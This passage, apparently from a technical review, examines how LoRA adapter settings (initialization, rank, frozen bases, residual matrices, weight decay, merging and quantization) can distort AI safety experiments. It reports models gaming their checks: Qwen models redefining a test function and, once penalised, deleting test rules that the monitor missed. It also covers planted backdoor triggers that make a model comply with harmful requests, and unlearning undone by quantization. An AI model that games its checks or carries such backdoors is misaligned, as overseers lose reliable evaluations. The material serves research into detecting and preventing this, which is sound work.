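Direct training has 1 in place of 2σ. With two factors, large pieces grow quickly and small ones hardly change, so training tends towards low rank even when nothing limits the rank. The effect is stronger for products of three or more matrices. The formula assumes that the two factors start balanced, which in LoRA's notation means BᵀB = AAᵀ. The default adapter does not meet this condition, because B starts at zero and A does not.

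Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the scale of the starting values changes the solution. In their simplest model, each weight βᵢ is the difference of two squares, and the numbers being squared all start at α. If gradient descent with very small steps fits the data, it reaches the fitting solution that minimises

α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = ∫₀ᶻ arcsinh(u/2) du.

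For large α this behaves like the sum of squared weights, and the solution is the one direct training would find. For small α it behaves like the sum of absolute weights, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. A moderately large α comes very close to the large-α limit, but getting close to the small-α limit can require an exponentially small α.

Which solution training finds can determine whether a model that fits its training data perfectly is of any use. If only a few of d inputs matter, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant inputs times log d when the initialization is very small, but in proportion to d when it is large.

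### Why the starting imbalance persists

Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, makes it possible to follow an unbalanced adapter exactly. The gradient formulas for A and B become

dA/dt = −sBᵀG and dB/dt = −sGAᵀ.

By the product rule,

d(AAᵀ)/dt = −s(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB) = d(BᵀB)/dt.

AAᵀ and BᵀB change at the same rate, so their difference, AAᵀ − BᵀB, stays constant regardless of the data or the length of training. In a default adapter, it always equals A₀A₀ᵀ.

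The simplest adapter has one number in each factor, w = uv, with s = 1. Let u start at a and v at zero, as A and B do, and let the loss push w upwards with constant strength g. Then du/dt = gv and dv/dt = gu, which gives u = a·cosh(gt), v = a·sinh(gt) and

w = (a²/2)·sinh(2gt).

The conserved quantity is u² − v² = a². It also determines the speed of learning, dw/dt = g√(a⁴ + 4w²). This speed is close to the constant ga², as in direct training, while w is far below a²/2, and approaches 2gw, the rule Arora and colleagues derived for balanced factors, once w is far above it. The formula for w also matches Woodworth and colleagues' model with α = a/2.

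If two such weights are pushed with strengths 1 and 0.5, then with a = 0.1 they reach 0.371 and 0.030 at t = 2.5, so a twofold difference in strength becomes a twelvefold difference in what the model learned. With a = 3, the stronger weight reaches 0.371 at about t = 0.04, when the weaker one is at 0.185, so the ratio is still 2.

The same calculation applies to the training example with inputs 1 and 0.5. As the error shrinks, the push on both weights weakens in the same proportion, so only the timing changes. The table gives the weights at which training stops. All four solutions fit the example exactly.

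| Training method | w₁ | w₂ | Norm | Prediction for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow on w directly | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Gradient flow on u and v, a = 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Gradient flow on u and v, a = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Equal-sized steps in u and v (idealised Adam) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

If w₂ stood for a harmful habit that the training data only weakly support, a test for that habit would measure about eight times as much of it with a = 3 as with a = 0.1, although neither run included a safety intervention. In a real model, it is hard to predict which tendency has the stronger gradient. Under the persona explanation of broad misbehaviour, in which training strengthens a general bad character, the broad tendency could have the stronger gradient.

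### From two weights to a real adapter

The formula carries over to a whole adapter when the gradient is constant and has rank one, G = −g·pqᵀ, where q is an input direction and p an output direction, both of unit length. The update's strength along this pair of directions is then

pᵀΔWq = (sa²/2)·sinh(2sgt), with a² = ‖A₀q‖² ≈ rσ²,

where σ² is now the variance of A₀'s entries. Random rows overlap very little with any particular input direction, so a is small. With the common default of σ² = 1/(3k), a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 columns has a ≈ 0.036. In this idealised setting, default LoRA would strongly favour whatever has the largest gradient.

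Raising the rank from 16 to 64 at the same σ² doubles a and weakens this preference. Rank can therefore affect which solution an adapter finds even when the lower rank could already fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues found a related effect in matrix factorization, where a larger inner dimension can remove the preference for low rank even if the starting values are small.

The length of training matters too. In the example with a = 0.1, the ratio of the two weights is 2.1 at t = 0.25, 3.1 at t = 1 and 12 at t = 2.5. The theorems describe training that continues until the fit is perfect, but many fine-tuning runs stop well before that. Lowering the learning rate for a fixed number of steps has the same effect as stopping early, so it changes the composition of the update as well as its size. This is a drawback of using a low-learning-rate run as a control for an intervention that shrinks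 the update.

Adam changes the result more. If it moves every trainable number by the same amount per step, u − v stays constant instead of u² − v², and both weights grow at the same speed whatever their gradients. The bias towards the stronger weight then disappears, as the last row of the table shows. Real adapters will not follow this calculation closely either, because strong and weak patterns share the same entries of A and B, and Adam adjusts individual entries rather than whole patterns. The linear theory shows that starting values can determine which perfect fit training finds, but we can't use it to predict which behaviour a language model trained with Adam will favour.

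### What theory about LoRA itself adds

Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, analyse adapters close to their starting point, where a linear approximation of the model is accurate. The first-step approximation s(B₀ΔA + ΔB·A₀) then describes the whole update, with ΔA and ΔB now the total changes in the two matrices. For squared error, they derive the solution that gradient descent converges to and show that it depends on A₀ and B₀. The scaling factor s does not affect the converged model's predictions for the training data.

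Under the linear approximation, the default B₀ = 0 leaves only the term ΔB·A₀. The update then responds only to the r input directions spanned by A₀'s random rows, however long training lasts, and a different random seed gives different directions. Some experiments suggest that the approximation holds for fine-tuned language models. Zheng and Proutiere note that there are few results outside this regime, and the detailed ones cover special cases such as rank-one adapters or tasks generated by a linear model.

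A newer theorem compares whole training runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, start B at zero and bound the distance between the weights that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach after T steps:

(1/T)·‖W_LoRA − W_full‖ ≤ MηΓ·‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖₂ + terms of order η².

M is an upper limit on the gradient's size, and Γ depends on the length of training and the smoothness of the loss, but not on A₀. The last norm is the largest factor by which the matrix I − A₀ᵀA₀ can stretch a vector. It is at least 1 whenever the rank is below the number of columns, and it equals 1 if A₀'s rows are orthonormal (of unit length and perpendicular to one another). Initialising A₀ with orthonormal rows therefore minimises the bound.

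The norm equals 1 for every A₀ whose squared singular values are all 2 or less. This includes orthonormal starting values, ordinary random ones at the usual ranks, and even A₀ = 0, with which the adapter would never learn anything. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect orthonormal values to work better than random ones. Its proof also assumes plain gradient descent with small steps on one linear layer, whereas the accompanying experiments train full language models with AdamW, a version of Adam.

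### A collapse in reinforcement learning

Those experiments are more informative than the theorem. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 17,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, with rank 16, α = 32 and an initial learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every adapter. They compared plain LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA with two new adapters. One new adapter uses the largest singular directions, as PiSSA does, and the other uses the smallest, as MiLoRA does, but both give A orthonormal rows and start B at zero. The table shows scores in per cent. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct.

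| Starting values | GSM8K, 1.5B model | AIME 2024, 1.5B model | Average of five tests, 1.5B model | Average of five tests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 75.6 | 72.2 | 62.4 | 30.4 |
| PiSSA | 9.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 24.7 |
| MiLoRA | 75.4 | 47.8 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| Orthonormal, largest directions | 75.6 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 36.0 |
| Orthonormal, smallest directions | 76.4 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 32.4 |

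The smaller model lost nearly all of its mathematical ability when trained with PiSSA. With both PiSSA and MiLoRA, the gradients became much larger than with plain LoRA, and the model's predictions changed faster between updates. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to such changes because the model generates its own training data. After one oversized update, its answers get worse, and it then trains on those answers.

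Several comparisons help separate the effect of the directions from the effect of step size. Letting the learning rate decay during training made MiLoRA behave almost like plain LoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in the run. OLoRA, which starts from nearly the same point as PiSSA but doesn't multiply the directions by their singular values, collapsed later and less severely. Dropping this multiplication from MiLoRA removed most of its instability. The orthonormal adapter built on the directions with the largest singular values had the best average on both models, so those directions are not harmful in themselves.

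An unsuitable learning rate may explain much of what remains. In the supervised comparisons by Lee and colleagues, PiSSA's best rate was a tenth of plain LoRA's, but here both started at 10⁻⁵. The 7B experiment tested three rates, and the orthonormal adapters beat plain LoRA at each one. That does not show how PiSSA would have done on the 1.5B model at 10⁻⁶.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also argue that the starting directions govern all of training, because the trained product BA remains concentrated in them. For PiSSA and MiLoRA, however, BA includes the starting matrix B₀A₀, which the frozen weights cancel out, so BA would be just as concentrated before the first training step. A fair test would examine s(BA − B₀A₀), the part that training added.

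### How a collapse can pass for better behaviour

None of these runs measured misbehaviour, but a collapse like PiSSA's would probably improve the score on many safety tests. For example, a model that can no longer write working code cannot write a working exploit, so it cannot earn its reward by exploiting a flaw in the checking program (reward hacking). A judge that looks for usable instructions for a crime will also find none in garbled text.

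In a hypothetical example, a healthy model writes 1,000 programs, of which 900 run and 270 of those contain an exploit. After training with an intervention, only 50 of 1,000 programs run, and 20 of those contain an exploit. The intervention appears to succeed because the exploit rate across all programs falls from 27% to 2%, but the rate among programs that run rises from 30% to 40%. The second comparison is also imperfect, since the 50 programs may come from unusually easy tasks, but it shows that the intervention has not taught the model to solve problems honestly.

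Partial collapses are harder to notice. MiLoRA scored 75.4% on GSM8K, close to plain LoRA's 75.6%, but fell from 72.2% to 47.8% on AIME 2024. A safety study that tested capability only on easy school mathematics would have missed this drop. If the misbehaviour it measured required long, difficult reasoning, the lost ability could explain why the model misbehaved less.

A collapse can also affect one condition and not the other. An intervention that adds a penalty or blocks a direction changes the gradients, which may be enough to make an unstable run collapse or to keep it stable. Chance can also determine whether a run collapses. On the 7B model, PiSSA averaged 55.6% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 44 points across runs, so at least one run must have lost most of the skill while others kept it. With a single run per condition, a difference between seeds could look like a large effect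 of the intervention.

### Poisoned labels and backdoors

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how an adapter's settings affect what a model learns from bad data. They trained BERT-large, an older language model, on six yes-or-no classification tasks, with five runs per setting. In one attack, they flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a short string of symbols to some examples and labelling all of those examples 1, so that the string would later trigger that answer.

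Flipped labels reduced accuracy more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew. LoRA resisted the backdoor better, by up to 30% on two of the tasks, but had no advantage on a third. It also did better against four other backdoor attacks. When the trigger was a writing style, accuracy was 85.5% with LoRA and 75.3% with full fine-tuning, but for an attack that left the labels correct, the figures were 92.4% and 91.8%.

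Liang and colleagues then varied the rank from 4 to 512. Low ranks were more vulnerable to flipped labels, with a threshold at about rank 16 on one task, while high ranks were more vulnerable to backdoors. They also changed the variance of A's starting values, from 0.001/k to 2/k. This made little difference to the damage from flipped labels, but smaller variances gave better and more consistent results under the backdoor attack. The size of the effect depended on the distribution they drew the values from. With 0.15% of the training data poisoned, raising the variance setting from 0.33 to 2 lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 88.5% for one distribution and from 93.1% to 92.6% for another. The first drop could be due to chance, because the standard deviation at the higher setting was 6.4 points.

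The backdoor results fit the scalar example. A trigger in a tiny share of the data produces a weak average gradient, and weak patterns lag behind in training when a is small. Since a² ≈ rσ², raising either the rank or the variance should help the model learn the trigger. But a randomly flipped label is also a weak pattern, so the same reasoning predicts that low-rank adapters would ignore flipped labels, and the experiments showed the opposite. Liang and colleagues' own theory, which assumes that the model stays in the linear regime, incorrectly predicts that the variance affects the damage from flipped labels. They suggest that this prediction fails because A changes during training.

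The learning rate may explain some of these results. Liang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low-rank LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for both high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. A tenfold difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is normal, but using different rates for low-rank and high-rank LoRA means that rank and learning rate changed together. Flipped labels might have harmed low-rank adapters more because the higher learning rate made them memorise more of the errors.

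The evidence from a modern generative model is weaker. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on instructions, 2% of which they had poisoned so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. Three kinds of backdoor succeeded 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% after LoRA. These percentages are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the test used 99 prompts. If so, the differences are only six, four and two prompts, too few to show that LoRA gives any protection.

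## What stays frozen, and what switching the adapter off removes

Switching off a default LoRA adapter restores the original model, but this is not true of several popular variants. Other variants freeze part of the adapter, which limits what training can change. Either difference can alter the result of a safety experiment even when the data and the intervention stay the same.

### Frozen weights and fixed bases

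Frozen weights belong to the original model, while a fixed basis is a part of the adapter that the experimenter sets at the start and never trains. For example, LoRA-FA keeps A at its random starting values and trains only B, which saves memory. Hugging Face also documents MiCA, which sets B to the output directions for the r smallest singular values of W₀, freezes it, and trains A from zero.

Some methods freeze both matrices and train only coefficients. Gangwar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *GIVA*, write the update of one such family as

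ΔW = ΓBΛA,

where Γ and Λ are diagonal matrices and the only trainable parts. For a matrix with d rows, that leaves d + r trainable numbers. VeRA fills A and B with random numbers and shares them across layers, while OSoRA takes them from the singular vectors of W₀. LoRA-XS puts a small trainable matrix between two frozen ones. SVFT trains a sparse set of coefficients on the singular vectors of W₀.

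The choice of basis matters more here than in ordinary LoRA, because training cannot correct it. Gangwar and colleagues report that VeRA needed rank 1,024 to match rank-16 LoRA on commonsense questions with a small Qwen 2 model, and took about 2.5 times as long to train. Their method, GIVA, takes A from the largest singular directions of the task's first gradient. On six language tests with RoBERTa-base, an older language model, GIVA at rank 8 averaged between 83.3 and 83.8, depending on how they chose B, while VeRA at rank 1,024 averaged 83.6. Most of RoBERTa-base's matrices have only 768 inputs, so VeRA's 1,024 random rows cover every input direction. GIVA did about as well with eight directions because they were chosen for the task.

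In a safety experiment, a basis taken from the gradient of harmful data would make the harmful behaviour easy to learn, and a random basis of the same rank could make it much harder. If a defence and its baseline use different bases, the difference in harmful answers may come from the basis rather than the defence.

### The residual matrix

A fixed basis need not affect what happens when the adapter is off. MiCA and GIVA both start with an update of zero and leave W₀ alone, so switching them off restores the original model. The problem arises with PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, whose starting product B₀A₀ is not zero. To cancel it, the software replaces the stored weights with the residual matrix

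W_res = W₀ − sB₀A₀.

Lee and colleagues omit s from this formula, which makes no difference in their experiments because they set s to 1. The adapter supplies the missing piece while it is on, so the model behaves normally, but switching it off removes that piece.

A two-by-two example shows how large the error can be. Suppose W₀ multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1. A rank-one PiSSA adapter takes the larger component, which leaves 0 and 1 in the stored weights. Training then raises the adapter's component from 3 to 3.3.

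| State of the model | Output for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Original model | (3, 1) |
| Start of training | (3, 1) |
| After training | (3.3, 1) |
| Trained adapter switched off | (0, 1) |
| Adapter reset to its starting values | (3, 1) |
| Trained adapter loaded onto the original weights | (6.3, 1) |

Comparing the trained model with the adapter on and off gives a difference of 3.3, eleven times the true change of 0.3. The last row shows a related mistake, in which someone downloads a PiSSA adapter without its residual weights and attaches it to the ordinary base model. The resulting model includes the starting piece twice, so a safety test would measure a different model from the one that was trained.

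The PEFT library can avoid both errors by converting a trained PiSSA adapter into an ordinary LoRA adapter. Training changed the weights by s(BA − B₀A₀). The difference BA − B₀A₀ has rank at most 2r, and it equals the product of two matrices, one with B and −B₀ side by side and the other with A stacked on A₀. The converted adapter is applied to the original weights, so switching it off restores them.

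*GoRA* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing non-zero initialisations for altering the stored weights. It instead leaves W₀ unchanged and chooses B₀ so that the starting adapter approximates a gradient step, −γG. Switching the adapter off then gives the original model, but training starts from that model plus a non-zero adapter. The same is true when someone resumes training an existing adapter.

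| Adapter | Model at the start of training | Model with the adapter off |
|---|---|---|
| Default LoRA, MiCA, GIVA | Original | Original |
| PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA | Original | Original minus sB₀A₀ |
| GoRA | Original plus an approximate gradient step | Original |
| Adapter resumed from earlier training | Original plus the earlier training | Original |

Trained biases, the constants that some layers add to their output, cause a smaller discrepancy. LoRA software can train biases along with the adapter, and according to MindNLP, the model will then differ from the base model even with the adapter disabled.

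### Baselines and ablations

Many studies use the model with its adapter disabled as the "before" condition. With PiSSA, disabling the adapter removes the largest singular components of every adapted matrix, so this baseline may produce mostly garbled text and few harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning would then appear to have introduced harmful behaviour that the original model already had.

Ablations have the same problem. To locate a behaviour, a researcher might switch the adapter off in one layer at a time and see when the behaviour disappears. If this also removes an important part of each layer's original weights, the behaviour may disappear whichever layer the researcher chooses. The right ablation resets the adapter to B₀A₀, which returns that layer to its state before training.

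Hugging Face's *Helper methods* describes a tool for partial ablation, which multiplies the adapter's scale by a number between 0 and 1. For a default adapter, this moves the weights in a straight line between the original and the fine-tuned model. In the PiSSA example, a multiplier of 0.5 gives a first output of 1.65, but the midpoint between the original and trained models is 3.15. A plot of harmful answers against the multiplier for a PiSSA adapter would therefore mostly show general damage to the model.

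### Penalties that use the disabled adapter as a reference

A reference model matters even more when it affects training. The penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested compares the trained model's predictions with those of the same model with its adapter off. With a default adapter, the two agree at the start, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. With an uncorrected PiSSA adapter, the penalty is positive from the start, and its gradient moves the model towards the damaged residual model. A stronger penalty would do more damage and might also reduce harmful answers, so the defence could appear to work better at higher strength.

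Resuming training on an existing adapter can make the penalty do the opposite of what was intended. Suppose a team trains refusals into an adapter, then continues training it on user data with a penalty meant to preserve those refusals. If the reference is the model with the adapter disabled, it is the model from before refusal training, so the penalty trains the refusals out. The team would get the intended reference by first merging the refusal adapter into the weights, then training a new adapter on top.

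Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also needs a reference. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), with the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]).

Here π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to an answer, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* suggests disabling the adapter to obtain the reference model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the TRL library, defines the default reference as the model's state before DPO training starts. Both definitions give the same reference model for a new default adapter, but not for PiSSA, GoRA or a resumed adapter. TRL also lets the user supply a separate reference model, which removes the ambiguity but takes more memory.

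If the trained and reference models are identical at the start, both ratios equal 1 and the first loss value is log 2, about 0.693. A clearly different value means the reference is not the starting model. For a direct penalty on the difference in predictions, the first value should be zero.

### A consistency loss built on the disabled adapter

Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, uses the disabled adapter throughout. The study examines system prompts that give a model a role or character, such as "You are a librarian helping a patron find reliable sources." These traits change which requests a model refuses. For Gemma-4-E2B, averaged over 12 traits, assigning a trait reversed the model's decision on 18% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones.

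Cao's remedy trains the model with a trait to resemble the original model without one. First, Cao records how each of the 12 traits shifts the activations for harmful prompts at one layer. The four main directions of these shifts, the rows of a matrix U, account for 77 to 79% of their variance. Training then minimises

‖(h_θ(x, τ) − h_θ₀(x, τ₀))Uᵀ‖² / (‖h_θ₀(x, τ₀)‖² + ε),

where h is the activation for request x, τ is a trait, τ₀ means no trait, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reference θ₀ is the same model with its rank-16 adapter disabled. Cao does not report the adapter's starting values. With the usual default the reference is exact, but with PiSSA the method would teach the model to imitate its own residual.

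The trained model can move away from its reference even when the reference is exact. Without a trait, Gemma refused 77% of harmful requests before tuning and 91.8% afterwards, although perfect imitation would have kept the figure at 77%. The loss never compares the two models on prompts without a trait, and the adapter changes those answers too. Cao suggests that the shared update also makes the model's internal separation of harmful requests more stable. A general rise in refusals is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma refused slightly fewer harmless requests after tuning (24.1%, down from 25.4%).

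### How much a small subspace can reach

A restricted adapter can make an intervention irrelevant. Take a layer with 4,096 outputs and a fixed B of rank 16, as in MiCA, and let v be an output direction of length 1 that a researcher wants to block. Everything the adapter writes lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. If v is random, its squared length of 1 is spread evenly, on average, over 4,096 perpendicular directions, so the subspace contains

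16/4096 = 0.39%

of it, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. That share is also an upper limit on how much of the squared length of any adapter output can point along v. Blocking v therefore removes at most about 0.4% of what the adapter writes.

A study with this design would probably find that blocking the direction of an unwanted concept has no effect. Blocking a random control direction would have no effect either, so the intervention would look useless. The same intervention might have worked if the adapter had been free to write along v.

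The opposite error is also possible if the researcher derives the concept direction from the adapter's own updates. That direction lies mostly inside the subspace, while a random control lies almost entirely outside it, so the concept direction would beat the control even if its meaning were irrelevant. A placebo direction built the same way as the real one, like the vampire direction in a reward-hacking study, is a fairer comparison.

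Limits on the input side, by contrast, can make learning less precise without preventing it. An adapter with a fixed random A captures only about 0.4% of the squared length of a typical input, but B can grow to compensate. The drawback is more interference between inputs. Two unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, but after A reduces them to 16 numbers, their cosine is typically about 1/√16, or 0.25. An update that changes the response to one input by 1 unit will therefore change the response to an unrelated one by about 0.25 units in a random direction, compared with about 0.016 units under full fine-tuning.

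In ordinary LoRA, training can also change A. In a layer this wide, A's entries start with a default standard deviation of about 0.009, and Adam changes each entry by roughly the learning rate per step. Moving an entry by one standard deviation would therefore take about 90 steps in a consistent direction at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, or about 900 at 10⁻⁵. A short run at a low learning rate behaves much like one with A fixed, but a longer run can align A with the inputs that matter.

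Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, use the same starting geometry to estimate which adapters receive the most gradient. They show that, for the default start, the expected squared gradient reaching B is proportional to the reach r/k, where k is the number of inputs:

(s²r/3k) × the average squared gradient of the full weight matrix.

In Qwen3-8B, one feed-forward matrix in layer 6 accounted for 14.7 to 18.2% of the total over 252 matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single adapter on the corresponding matrix in layer 1 gave an average score of 61.8 on six general tests, compared with 58.2 for adapters throughout the model. Both setups used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so better tuning might change which scored higher. Still, freezing one matrix could slow learning much more than its share of the parameters suggests.

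### Why a random control can still have an effect

Cao tested whether the four trait directions mattered by replacing them with a random four-dimensional subspace. Llama-3.2-3B's activations have 3,072 dimensions, so such a subspace contains on average 0.13% of a shift's squared length. This control had a substantial effect, although the reach calculation might suggest it would have none. All figures in the table are percentages.

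| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests refused | Harmful-request decisions changed by a trait | Harmless requests refused | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 71.4 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 52.8 |
| Random subspace | 74.3 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 50.9 |
| Trait subspace | 77.8 | 5.7 | 15.5 | 52.7 |

The random subspace produced 45% of the gain in refusals and 58% of the reduction in changed decisions, probably because Cao used the subspace in a training loss rather than to block a direction. AdamW's step size is largely independent of the overall size of the loss, so a very small penalty can produce steps as large as a big one. Weakening the trait's influence generally may also be the easiest way to shrink its effect along four random directions.

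The trait subspace still did better, most clearly on harmless requests, where the random version refused 22%. Its advantage on harmful requests is less certain. The gap in refusals was 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the two sets of answers to the 700 harmful prompts are treated as independent. Cao ran this control on only one of the three models.

### Weight decay has different anchors

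Weight decay shrinks every trainable number slightly at each step, usually to limit overfitting. AdamW does this by multiplying each one by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. In full fine-tuning, decay shrinks the original weights and any changes from training, so it pulls the weights towards zero. With a default adapter, decay shrinks only A and B, so it pulls the weights back towards W₀. With PiSSA, decay pulls them towards the residual matrix.

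Over 5,000 steps with λ = 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay alone would shrink A and B by about 10% each and their product by 18%. For PiSSA, that would remove 18% of the model's largest singular components unless the gradient restored them. Full fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate would shrink every weight by 1%. With λ = 0.01, the figures fall to about 2% for the adapter product and 0.1% for full fine-tuning, so the effect is often small.

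If the original model has refusal training, weight decay on a default LoRA adapter helps preserve it, while weight decay in full fine-tuning erodes it along with everything else. An experiment that uses the same decay coefficient λ for both therefore applies a mild safety intervention only in the LoRA run.

Weight decay can also affect which solution training finds. If it acts as a sum-of-squares penalty on A and B, the smallest penalty for a given product BA is proportional to the product's nuclear norm, which favours updates made of a few strong rank-one components. The penalty also gradually reduces the starting imbalance AAᵀ − BᵀB, which gradient flow would otherwise preserve. AdamW's decay only approximates such a penalty, so these results are a rough guide to its effect.

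### Merging and rounding

After training, developers often merge the adapter into the model to make it run faster. PyTorch's merging code adds (α/r)BA to the stored weights and deletes A and B. The merged model is mathematically identical to the unmerged one, but computers store weights with limited precision, so rounding can make the two differ.

The common bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, which includes 0.02, neighbouring values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. A stored weight is already one of these values, so adding less than half the gap, about 0.00006, leaves it unchanged after rounding. If every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix were near 0.02, an update of 0.00005 per entry would have a Frobenius norm of 0.2, but merging would erase it completely. The unmerged adapter would keep its effect because the model computes sBAx separately.

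The smallest change that survives merging depends on the size of the weight, because bfloat16 values lie closer together near zero. Merging generally loses changes smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4% of the weight. Short runs at low learning rates are the most likely to produce changes this small. With rank 16, s = 2 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 100 steps in a consistent direction would bring B's entries to about 0.001 and typical entries of the update to about 0.00007, close to the threshold for a weight of 0.02. A safety effect measured before merging could then shrink or vanish in the released model.

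Unmerging an adapter does not always restore the original weights. If a merge adds 0.01 to a weight of 0.0001, the result is rounded, because bfloat16 values in that range are 0.00006 apart. Subtracting 0.01 can then miss the original value by up to 30%. A model that has been merged and unmerged is therefore a less reliable baseline than a fresh copy of the original.

Rounding can also distort comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If the software stores all the weights only in bfloat16, a full fine-tuning step of 10⁻⁵ is too small to change a weight of 0.02, however many times it is repeated. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, where bfloat16 can represent much smaller changes. The fully fine-tuned model may therefore learn little from harmful data and look safer than the LoRA model. TRL's DPO trainer avoids this by default because it loads models in 32-bit precision.

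### Does unlearning survive 4-bit quantization?

Quantization stores weights with even fewer digits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced across a block of weights that runs from −0.06 to 0.06, they are 0.008 apart. A change of 0.0004 would move only about 5% of the weights to a different level, and the other 95% would get the same value as in the original model.

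This matters for unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or dangerous instructions. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods that also try to preserve general ability. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. They suggest that these methods change the weights so little that quantization often gives the original and unlearned models the same values. Still, rounding does not erase small changes completely, because the few weights that cross to another level move by a full 0.008. The change survives when averaged over many weights, but with much more noise.

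*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that unlearning through LoRA withstands 4-bit quantization better than full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. LoRA is usually trained at higher learning rates, so the advantage may come more from larger changes to individual weights than from low rank. Comparing the two methods at equal update size would help separate these explanations. Developers can protect the update from rounding by quantizing only the base model and keeping the adapter separate at higher precision. However, anyone with the files can then delete the adapter and recover the knowledge it suppressed.

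## A reward-hacking defence that worked with a meaningless direction

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. In one task from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the language model Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and a function named run_tests() checks its answers. The model can cheat by defining its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. When nothing discouraged this, Qwen learned to do it in every run, within about 100 training steps.

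If training penalises the hacks that a monitor detects, the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the larger Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which it could edit the test. Their monitor caught only tests that the model had rewritten to pass trivially. Penalising these rewrites eliminated them, but the model then deleted one of the test's rules in about 26% of its answers.

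Gradient routing lets a model learn an unwanted behaviour but tries to confine it to a part of the network that developers can delete. In a 2026 experiment with two LoRA adapters, this method appeared to stop reward hacking completely. It worked equally well when the experimenter replaced the direction meant to identify hacking with one that contrasted vampires and werewolves.

### How gradient routing works

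Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by weights that depend on the training example, which lets them choose which parts of the network each example can change. In a simple version, the network has a part D to deploy and a part Q to discard. Let mᵢ be 1 if example i carries a label for unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let ℓᵢ be its loss. Then

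gradient for D = Σ(1 − mᵢ)∇_D ℓᵢ, and gradient for Q = Σ∇_Q ℓᵢ.

Both parts help produce the model's output on every example. Training on labelled examples updates only Q, while training on all other examples updates both parts. After training, the developer deletes Q.

Some unwanted examples will have no label, so they will also change D. Cloud and colleagues argue that the method can still work because of an effect they call absorption. Q learns features from the labelled examples, and these features also help with similar unlabelled ones. This reduces the prediction errors on those examples, so training on them does less to teach D the same features.

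The experiment used a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing the labelled ones and then deleting Q removed more of what the model had learned about such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, but it also worsened performance on other stories. A rival method that runs only one of the two parts on each example did not have this benefit. That fits absorption, because features in Q cannot reduce errors on an example that never passes through Q.

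The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. In a five-by-five grid world, routing with labels on 5% of episodes did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. However, in a later reanalysis, an ordinary baseline matched routing when its training was stopped early.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the part of a model that is kept. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to a few dedicated neurons and attention heads. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens (word pieces), unlabelled. The remaining model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked.

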